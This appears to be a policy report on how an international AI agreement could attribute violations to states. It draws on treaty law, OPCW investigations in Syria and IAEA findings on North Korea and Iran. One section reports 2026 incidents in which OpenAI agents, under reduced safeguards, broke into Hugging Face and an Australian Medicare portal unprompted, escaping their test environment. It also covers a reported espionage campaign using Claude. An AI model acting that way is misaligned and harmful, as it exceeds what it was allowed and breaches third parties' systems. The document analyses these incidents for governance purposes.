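Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state's responsibility for a company depends very little on whether the state controls it. States bear responsibility for "national activities in outer space" whether a government agency or a private entity carries them out, and private activities require the state's authorisation and "continuing supervision". The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. It allowed companies to operate there on condition that their governments took responsibility for them.

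Under a rule like this, the Verifier would need to prove only that the run took place and that it was a national activity of the accused state. An AI laboratory would need a licence for large runs and would have to accept its government's supervision, because the government would be held responsible for its mistakes. Governments would probably object to such a rule.

- Private AI work is much harder to supervise than private spaceflight. Governments carried out almost every launch in 1967, and nobody can launch a rocket unnoticed. A government can't watch every tenant of every rented chip in the same way, so it would risk answering for runs it had no realistic means of discovering.
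- The treaty does not define "national activities", so it would not settle which state answers when the tenant, the chips and the provider are in three different countries. If the agreement picked only the tenant's state, violators would register companies wherever supervision was weakest. If it picked all three, a country would answer for strangers who merely rented its machines.
- The rule makes no distinction between a government that ordered a violation and one that a company deceived. Negotiators could deal with this in the penalties. Any responsible state might have to stop the run and see that the weights were destroyed, while sanctions would require proof that officials knew.

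Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires less of states than the Outer Space Treaty does. Each state must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids states to do, and must extend that law to its own citizens abroad. It must also not permit forbidden activities in any place under its control. A private violation does not by itself put the state in breach. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, two years before the Convention took effect. Had the Convention applied, Japan would have had to answer only for its laws and policing, whereas a rule modelled on the Outer Space Treaty would have made it answer for the attack itself.

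An AI version of the chemical weapons rule would expose a laboratory's managers to prosecution at home. Governments would find this easier to accept, although a country whose legislature dislikes regulating AI might still resist creating a new criminal offence. The objections would come mainly from the other parties, because a government can pass a law and quietly neglect to enforce it, leaving them to show that the neglect was deliberate. The chemical weapons rule also applies abroad only to individual citizens. The same limit in an AI agreement would leave a large gap, because it would not cover a company that trained a forbidden model through a foreign subsidiary.

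### A violation that the government tolerated

Suppose that in the invented case of the 50,000 chips, the energy ministry had lent money for the data centre. In the third week of the ninety-day run it noticed the flat power load and guessed the cause. It did nothing, because it wanted the country to have a strong model. The rules give different answers on these facts:

| Rule | What the government answers for | What the Verifier has to prove |
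|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Nothing | That officials directed this run |
| Overall control, if extended to companies | Probably nothing, since a loan falls short of planning | That officials helped plan and supervise the laboratory's work |
| Due diligence duty in the agreement | Its failure to act, from about the third week | That officials knew, or should have known, and could have intervened |
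| Rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's | Permitting the run, or having no law against it | That officials let the run continue, or that the law was missing |
| Rule like the Outer Space Treaty's | The run itself, from the first day | That the run was a national activity |

Whether a state answers for the training run itself or only for failing to stop it affects what the other parties can demand. A state must end its wrongful act and, as far as possible, restore the earlier situation, which here would mean deleting the weights. If the government answers only for its inaction, it can argue, as Serbia could when Bosnia sought compensation, that nobody has shown that acting would have stopped the run in time. An agreement could avoid this argument by requiring governments to remove the gains from any violation on their territory, whoever was to blame.

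The ministry's guess would also be hard to prove. The Verifier can formally notify the government of what it has detected, perhaps through an incident channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up. The government could then no longer claim ignorance, so any later toleration of the run would be much easier to prove. This works only if the Verifier detects the run before it ends, and a complicit government could use the warning to help the laboratory remove the evidence.

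### The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

A state can also be accused when no person or organisation in it has been publicly identified. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made such an accusation in 2025. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described suspicious activity that the company had detected in mid-September. The attackers had used Claude against roughly thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded against a few. Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. In a longer report, Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and stated the Chinese link as a fact, without giving its grounds.

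Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the grounds for linking the campaign to the Chinese state in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

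The overlap with earlier groups is probably the strongest evidence, but it is only as reliable as the earlier attributions. Other governments would have been interested in many of the same targets. Anyone in the same time zone could keep the same office hours, and an impostor could imitate both the hours and the holiday. The pieces of evidence support one another, and Anthropic could see the accounts and the activity directly, so its conclusion may well be right. But a foreign ministry asked to act on that conclusion would have had to take most of the evidence on trust.

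Outside experts complained about this. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the published report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has entered their systems. US and allied government agencies had recently published such indicators for other Chinese operations. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Those recipients could test part of the claim, but China and neutral governments could not. Publishing the indicators would have helped outsiders check the overlap in infrastructure, but it would not have shown who gave the orders.

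Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a major American model, when they had private models and were likely to be caught. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The same choice would also make sense for an attacker who wanted China to be blamed. No public evidence specifically supports that reading or rules it out.

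The law of state responsibility has no category called "state-sponsored". The operation was China's act under Article 4 if officers of the ministry ran it, or under Article 8 if the ministry hired contractors and told them which organisations to break into. If the ministry merely paid a group that chose its own targets, then under the Nicaragua judgment China would be responsible for the payments but not for the break-ins. Anthropic's public evidence does not show which of these happened. A high-confidence assessment that a group is Chinese and has state backing therefore does not establish that the break-ins were legally China's act. There was also no AI agreement for China to have broken.

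The case also shows a problem with copying the Outer Space Treaty. The attackers used an American company's model, presumably on computers that the company owned or rented. Unless the agreement defined national activities carefully, the United States could have to answer for a suspected Chinese operation. Under a due diligence rule, the United States would have a good defence, because Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities during its ten-day investigation.

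### Acts that no human ordered

People chose the targets in the 2025 campaign. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) got into other organisations' systems without being told to.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The discovery was partly accidental. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI had investigated internally and asked for the credentials involved to be revoked, then learned that they already had been. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the models had been operating under reduced safeguards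 and had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. In its own report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs weeks earlier. A due diligence inquiry would focus on who knew what in those weeks. The outside reviewers had no mandate to examine them, so the public account of that period relies on what OpenAI itself has said.

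The second incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 30 days after the discovery, through an inbox for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the prime minister's office on 19 September.

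ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI explained the month's delay by its need to validate and investigate the facts. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia needed the company both to detect the breach and to attribute it. If a rule had required a report within, say, three days of discovery, OpenAI would have violated it by 15 August, on undisputed facts.

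Under the general rules, the United States is not responsible for either incident. OpenAI is not a state organ, it was not using public powers, and there is no sign that officials directed the agents or adopted their conduct. In the Hugging Face case the victim was also American, so no other state had an obvious claim. Australia's response to the Medicare breach focused on the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a criminal offence.

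A due diligence claim would not have helped Australia much, because the Medicare access came before the public learned from the Hugging Face attack what such agents could do. Washington could plausibly say it had no warning. That defence would be much weaker for a similar breach after August 2026, because it is now public that a leading laboratory's agents escaped their test environment.

A rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's fits these incidents poorly because criminal law usually requires a person who intended the act. States would have to create an offence of running dangerous agents carelessly. Under a rule like the Outer Space Treaty's, Australia could have held Washington responsible without finding a guilty person. Washington would resist this rule most, since it would have to answer for an experiment inside a private company that the company itself did not notice for nearly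 eight weeks.

If a government agency had run the agents itself, the law would most naturally treat them as the agency's tools, because Article 8 refers to persons and groups, and an AI agent is neither. The agency's acts are the state's, even when they go beyond what superiors authorised. Spain defended that principle in 1898 by arguing that if disobedience were an excuse, there would usually be no way to prove whether an official had followed orders. The argument is even stronger for software, because a government could deliberately use agents to break a rule and then call the result a malfunction.

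A government could still escape responsibility by hiring a company to run the agents. A state that gives a private contractor lawful instructions is not normally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. An agreement could close this gap by making the state responsible for whatever an agent does in work the state commissioned. For agents that companies run for their own purposes, the agreement could treat the agent's acts as the company's and apply whichever rule covers companies.

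Investigators would still want to know whether a claimed malfunction was genuine, because a deliberate violation deserves a harsher response. The operator owns the instructions and activity logs that could show this, and examining them is slow even when the operator cooperates. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search some 50 petabytes of its own records for similar incidents.

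## Who names the violator, and how certain the finding must be

An agreement can authorize a technical staff, a council of governments, a court or the parties themselves to apply the rules of state responsibility to the facts of a case. It can also set a standard of proof, meaning how certain investigators must be before they name a violator. Syria is probably the most useful case to study, because governments at first denied chemical weapons inspectors the power to assign blame, then granted it, let it lapse and gave it to another body.

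The inspectors came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 193 member states meet in a Conference, 41 of them sit on its Executive Council, and a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, carries out inspections. Syria joined in 2013, during its civil war, and by January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of the entire stockpile Syria had declared.

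### How inspectors gained, lost and regained the power to blame

In April 2014, the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not to identify who had. In August 2015, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN ran with the OPCW, to identify the people, groups or governments behind the attacks. It assigned blame for six attacks, holding the Syrian government responsible for four (Masterson 2020, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*) and the Islamic State group for two.

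The Mechanism needed the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, has a veto, to renew its mandate. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017. Two days later the Mechanism blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that had killed about 100 people. Further Russian vetoes in November ended the Mechanism's work. Inspectors could again confirm attacks but not assign blame, which Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, called a "major gap" (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

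Governments that wanted the power restored took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. Britain and 30 other countries proposed that the Secretariat should identify the perpetrators in Syria. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, records that in June 2018 the Conference rejected five amendments and adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The Conference needs two-thirds of those voting for or against, so the proposal passed with 77 per cent of those votes, although its supporters made up 42 per cent of the membership.

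The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against. A budget to pay for the new work failed in the Council by one vote, but the Conference then passed it.

| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference | Have the Secretariat identify perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
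| October 2018 | Council | Budget that included this work | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Conference | Budget that included this work | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
| July 2020 | Council | Give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons | 29 | 3 | 9 | Passed |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |
| July 2026 | Council | Restore Syria's rights | – | – | – | Consensus |

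Outside Syria, the June 2018 decision did much less. The Conference asked the Director-General for proposals on helping states identify perpetrators when they were investigating an attack on their own territory and requested help. A government that had carried out the attack itself would be very unlikely to make such a request.

### What the new team could investigate, and on what proof

The OPCW Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (OPCW, 2019) counts at least 39 incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that a chemical weapon was used or probably used. The team could not reopen the six that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had decided, which left 33, and it chose nine to start with. It also could not examine attacks that the Mission had not confirmed. *Syria stands formally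 accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that this excluded the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, which predated the Mission.

The team explained its powers in its first report, published on 8 April 2020 (OPCW 2020). It took "perpetrators" to mean anybody directly or indirectly involved, including governments, and it counted staging an attack with real chemicals as a use of chemical weapons. But it could only establish facts. The governments in the Council and the Conference had to decide whether Syria had broken the Convention, and only a court could convict anybody. The team could not force anybody to testify or hand over documents. Syria did not recognise it and refused to give its coordinator a visa.

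The team therefore worked from outside the country. It used the Mission's records, the Mechanism's archives, information from 16 member states, satellite images, videos, laboratory analyses and 20 interviews of its own. It also approached groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Syria Civil Defence, the rescuers known as the White Helmets. The team had heard accusations that the White Helmets staged attacks.

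The team named a perpetrator only when it had "reasonable grounds". It defined this as enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that somebody was involved. Judges at the International Criminal Court use the same threshold for issuing an arrest warrant. They require "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The team described its standard as consistent with those in criminal prosecutions, but that is true only of the start of a prosecution.

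The Joint Investigative Mechanism had graded evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and the wording of its Khan Shaykhun finding matches the lowest grade. The new team had only one standard, so readers could not tell from its conclusions whether a case had barely met it or far exceeded it.

### From a bomb fragment to an air force

Rebels held the town of Ltamenah, north of the city of Hama, in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on its southern outskirts on 24 and 30 March, and a cylinder of chlorine on its hospital on 25 March. To reach the sarin findings, it had to identify the bomb, the chemical and the aircraft.

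Syria had built two types of chemical aerial bomb, the M4000 and the MYM6000. The main remnant from 24 March was a heavy, cone-shaped piece of metal. Its inner wall did not match an MYM6000, so specialists judged that it likely came from the nose of an M4000. The remains from 30 March were better and included a tail fin, two filling plugs, part of the paddle that mixes the chemicals inside the bomb, and a fuze. The fuze had worked normally on impact, so it was unlikely that somebody had blown up an empty bomb on the ground.

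The chemical evidence relied on samples that the OPCW already held from Syria's declared stockpile of DF, a compound that was mixed with other ingredients inside the bomb to make sarin. Laboratories analysed five of these samples, and one laboratory made fresh sarin from two of them for comparison. The chemicals it produced correlated strongly with those found at Ltamenah. Masterson describes one of these chemicals, phosphorus hexafluoride, which the OPCW regards as a marker of Syrian production. Laboratories also found traces of sarin production inside the two filling plugs. The plugs were intact and hard to open, so it is very unlikely that somebody added the traces later.

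To identify the aircraft, the team used flight data and reports from networks of people who warned civilians of approaching planes. On 30 March an Su-22 left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and returned at 6:03. Only the Syrian air force flew that type in the area. Witnesses put the strike at about six, but the plane must have dropped its bomb at least a few minutes earlier to cover the roughly 95 kilometres back to Shayrat by 6:03. The team judged the times consistent, which seems fair if the witnesses were rounding.

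The Su-22s belonged to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division, which was ultimately under the commander-in-chief, President Bashar al-Assad. The team also obtained information that on 21 March senior Republican Guard officers had passed on orders to former members of Syria's chemical weapons unit to prepare items for the defence of Hama. It concluded that such attacks happen only on orders from the highest level of the armed forces, but it could not establish who ordered these three attacks. Masterson writes that the team confirmed Assad as the "lead decision maker". This slightly overstates the finding, because the team was describing his general authority over the armed forces.

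The missing order did not affect Syria's responsibility as a state, because an air force is a state organ. If a private AI laboratory had broken a rule, a missing order would have been the most important part of the case.

The evidence for the chlorine attack was weaker. Chlorine has many industrial uses, and no single chemical identifies its source. The team could not recover the cylinder, and a medical expert could not conclude with high confidence that chlorine had caused the symptoms. Much of the evidence concerned how the cylinder was delivered. The hole in the hospital roof was at least 50 centimetres wide, enough for the cylinder, which was about 38. Marks on the cylinder suggested that it had been in a steel frame of the kind used for helicopter drops, and witnesses described a helicopter. None of the government's opponents had aircraft in the area. The conclusion is probably right,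 but the team stated it in the same words as the much stronger sarin findings.

The team also considered whether rebels had staged the attacks. Rebels might have captured Syrian weapons, but Syria insisted that it had always fully controlled its stockpile and had destroyed or used all its M4000s by November 2013. These claims weakened the best alternative explanation. Rebels might instead have collected contaminated fragments from an old test range, but the team learned that Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard agent, not sarin. It was also hard to see why anybody would stage the attack of 24 March and then publicise it so little that inspectors first heard of it while investigating Khan Shaykhun.

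### The penalty and its reversal

The finding did not itself penalise Syria. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah. It also ordered inspections of the airbases twice a year. The motion passed with one more vote than it needed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended some of its rights, including voting in the Conference and the Council, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member state had received such a sanction before, according to Newsday. L'Orient Today described the suspension as largely symbolic.

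By then four years had passed since the attacks. The team began work only in month 26 and published its finding in month 36, so the political fight over who could investigate took much longer than the investigation.

The team later blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018, and Syria's foreign ministry called that report "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). The team also blamed Syrian forces for the chlorine attack on Douma the same year, which killed 43 named people (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*). Its fourth report, in 2024, blamed the Islamic State for a mustard attack on Marea in 2015.

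Assad fell in December 2024. In February 2025 a member of the team entered Syria for the first time, on a visit with the Director-General (OPCW, 2026). The team's fifth report, in January 2026, blamed the Syrian air force for dropping a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people (EEAS's *Syria*, 2026). The new authorities gave investigators "full and unfettered access", according to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*.

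In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared (Associated Press (2026)). This makes the old government's assurances about its stockpile much less credible. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) argues that the finds include a substance linking Syria's weapons programme to the sarin used at Ltamenah. If the OPCW confirms this, it would be a useful check on the 2020 finding. But SNHR is an advocacy group, and the new government has an interest in blaming the old one.

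Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a draft by Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. The Conference had suspended those rights until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure the Council had demanded, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). In 2026 the OPCW instead cited a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported. The suspension had not brought Assad's government into compliance in almost four years.

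### Objections to the mandate, the evidence and the investigators

McLeish quotes the main legal objections. Russia said that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states and that attribution was an important part of that power. Iran said the Convention gave the Secretariat no right to assign responsibility. Other opponents said the members would have to amend the Convention first.

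The team replied that the Convention lets the Conference decide any matter related to it and requires the Secretariat to do what the Conference delegates. The Convention's inspection rules also require investigators to report information that might identify a weapon's origin. Russia's argument is weaker, because the team only named Syria and the governments decided whether to punish it. Iran's is harder to answer, because reporting clues about a weapon's origin is less than naming a government, and nothing in the Convention expressly authorizes the Secretariat to name one. An AI agreement could avoid the dispute by expressly granting the power to name violators.

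The evidence had weaknesses too. The Fact-Finding Mission had acknowledged that immediate access to a site gives the best chance of collecting good evidence (OPCW, 2017). At Ltamenah other people collected the samples, and inspectors received the main fragment from 24 March nearly eleven months later. The team reconstructed the fragment's custody from interviews and from videos whose location a specialist institute had checked. It set aside another fragment because it could not confirm its custody or origin. These precautions answer much of the objection, and Syria had created part of the problem by refusing access. But the OPCW classified the annex comparing the sarin samples, so member states, including Russia, can read it but independent scientists cannot.

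A letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) challenged the team's impartiality, claiming that Western countries had imposed the team on the OPCW and that its conclusions were "entirely predictable". The team's later finding against the Islamic State weakens this objection, as does its staffing, since the 13 nationalities it listed in 2019 included none of the Security Council's five permanent members. The objection is stronger when it concerns information, because the team relied partly on what governments chose to give it, and governments that opposed it gave little or nothing.

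Russia was not a neutral critic either. McLeish reports that in April 2018 Dutch intelligence stopped Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks. An AI inspectorate would be a more attractive target, because it might hold model weights and trade secrets as well as evidence.

### Who should decide in an AI agreement

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, compares how earlier agreements organised inspections, using 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. States inspected each other in 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms. Institutions inspected in 47.4 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms and 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. The counts behind these last two percentages are small, as they are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms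 and 3 of 61 bilateral ones.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores went to START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (53.74), all bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow. The multilateral Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. They conclude that multilateral agreements tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

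Both analyses came from a two-day research event in April 2026, and their scores depend on weights that the researchers chose. The six variables behind the scores also leave out whether inspectors may name a violator. Even so, the analyses suggest a difficult trade-off for AI. The United States and China might allow each other deeper access than they would give a large organisation, but a two-party agreement would usually have no neutral body to say who was right.

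If the parties to a bilateral agreement named violators themselves, each government would judge the other by its own standard of proof and would probably rely on intelligence it did not want to share. This might work for deciding which machines did the computing, because both sides could look at the same meter readings. It would work badly for deciding whether a government was behind a company's actions, because the accused government would deny it and nobody could break the tie. The two governments could jointly employ a small technical staff to state the facts, even if they kept every decision about penalties for themselves.

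**A technical secretariat.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Russia and Syria dismissed the OPCW's findings anyway, but 87 governments were willing to act on them. The researchers also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have historically not requested challenge inspections of a violator that a great power protects. Automatic triggers would solve only detection, so the agreement would also need to let the same inspectors go on to identify the responsible party without a second vote.

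The inspectorate would need comparison material before any dispute began, as the OPCW had with samples of Syrian DF, a sarin precursor. For AI, this could mean fingerprints of every declared model and sealed copies of cloud providers' customer records. The inspectorate would also need legal power to obtain records from companies, which the team in Syria never had.

Staff would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. But an attribution team could be small, so paying a few specialists much more than other inspectors might be affordable.

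Governments will probably insist on making the formal finding of non-compliance themselves, through a political council, as they do on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. If the council decided by consensus, any accused member could block a finding. In the Security Council, the United States and China could veto findings against themselves or any state either chose to protect. If an AI council copied the OPCW Council's voting rule, countries that depended on American or Chinese chips could block a finding by abstaining. Findings would be easier to reach if only votes for and against counted and the accused could not vote, but the United States and China may refuse to join on those terms.

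A council could instead use a reversed vote, in which the inspectorate's finding stands unless two-thirds of the members reject it. Abstaining would then help the finding stand. The inspectorate would have far more power under this rule, so governments would probably want a right of appeal.

**A court** could hear both sides and test the evidence, and its rulings would be harder to call political. But states usually have to consent to a court's jurisdiction. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council attempt to refer the war to it. Courts can also demand a lot of proof. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required evidence that was "fully conclusive" for charges as grave as genocide, and few accusations of covert government support for an AI laboratory would meet that standard. Courts are also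 slow. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a forbidden model could be obsolete before a judgment. A court would be better suited to hearing appeals, awarding compensation and trying individuals than to making the first finding.

### How much certainty to require

How certain investigators should be before naming a violator depends on what happens to the party they name. Suppose *F* is the harm from accusing an innocent party, *M* is the harm from failing to name a guilty one, and *p* is the probability that the suspect is guilty. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from naming the suspect and *pM* from staying silent, so naming is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

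If the only consequence is a request for customer records, a false finding might do a quarter as much harm as a missed violation, and a probability of violation above 20 per cent would be enough. If the consequence is an end to all chip sales, a false finding might do four times as much harm as a missed violation, and the threshold would be 80 per cent. These ratios are only illustrations. "Reasonable grounds" has no agreed number either, and two careful investigators could understand the phrase very differently.

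A single standard of proof for every decision would therefore be a poor choice. An AI agreement could require little evidence to open an investigation, reasonable grounds to name a party and order a temporary shutdown, and stronger evidence to impose lasting penalties. The inspectorate could also revive the Mechanism's practice of grading evidence, with separate grades for the site, the organisation and the state.

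In the invented case of the 50,000 chips, the inspectors might have overwhelming evidence about the data centre, sufficient evidence about the tenant and too little about the host government. The council could then shut down the run, bar the tenant from renting chips in any member state and demand the government's correspondence with the operator. The inspectors would not have accused the government of ordering the run.

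## Findings against a party that denies or obstructs

The investigators in Syria had to work out which of several armed forces had used a chemical weapon. In other disputes, everybody knows which government is accused, and the argument is about whether its conduct proves a breach. The result then depends largely on the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The accuser usually bears this burden and will probably fail to meet it without access, so a government that can keep investigators out has good reason to do so.

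Nuclear inspections move much of this burden to the accused. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check the declaration, an arrangement known as safeguards. If the inspectors cannot confirm that the declaration is correct and complete, the state must explain the discrepancy, and failing to do so can itself be a breach.

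The IAEA used to put less pressure on states. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), its older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. North Korea challenged the stricter approach almost immediately.

### North Korea's plutonium

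North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material and inspections began. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the dispute that followed. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results did not fit this account. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when somebody purified a sample. The IAEA warned North Korea that it could not rule out that more plutonium existed, whether "grams or kilograms".

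Waste from the process would have helped determine the quantity. IAEA officials visited two suspected waste sites in September 1992. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. The other was a building under military control, where they saw only one storey. Later information indicated that the building had an underground level, and the IAEA asked to go back and take samples there.

North Korea refused the inspection, partly because the site was military. The IAEA replied that it had no interest in non-nuclear military activities, but that military sites were not exempt from inspection. It offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets that would not make the inspection less effective.

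North Korea also objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party, the United States. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This is probably the best precedent for using secret evidence. Intelligence told the inspectors where to look, but the doubt came from material that North Korea had handed over, and the eventual finding relied on a refusal that nobody disputed. Even a government that distrusted American intelligence could agree that North Korea had refused access.

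The Director General formally demanded access on 9 February 1993. On 25 February the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing council, asked for a further report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, and the IAEA pointed out that North Korea's inspection duties continued until then. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal demand, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons.

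The Board treated the refusal as a breach of the duty to cooperate, but did not find that North Korea had built a weapon or diverted material to one. It left each government to draw its own conclusion about the plutonium. This made the finding easy to defend but left the most important question open. The Board's approach was more cautious than the presumption of guilt that Baker and colleagues take from nuclear non-proliferation.

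On 11 May 1993, the UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply. The Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal between the US and North Korea, kept inspectors in the country. But almost a decade after the finding, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration, despite many rounds of technical talks. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iran's undeclared sites

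The Board has found Iran in non-compliance twice, for different kinds of conduct. The 2005 finding mainly concerned failures to declare nuclear work that the IAEA had described in a November 2003 report. Iran had by then admitted much of it. The resolution also referred to Iran's history of concealment and the resulting "absence of confidence" that its programme was peaceful. The Board thus treated a state's past secrecy as a reason to demand more from that state.

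The resolution set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council, as RFE/RL (2005) noted. The Board made that report in February 2006. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions resolutions. A finding based on concealment eventually contributed to an agreement, though the agreement took ten years and needed the support of Russia and China.

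The finding of 12 June 2025 depended much more on Iran's failure to answer. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at places Iran had never declared. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board accused Iran of cleaning up sites and giving explanations that were not technically credible. Iran maintained it had declared everything. The Director General had concluded that nuclear material had been present at three undeclared sites, but he could not say whether Iran had since used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it hidden.

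The Board found that these failures to cooperate since 2019 were themselves non-compliance. As it had in 1993, it added that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, according to UN Geneva (2025).

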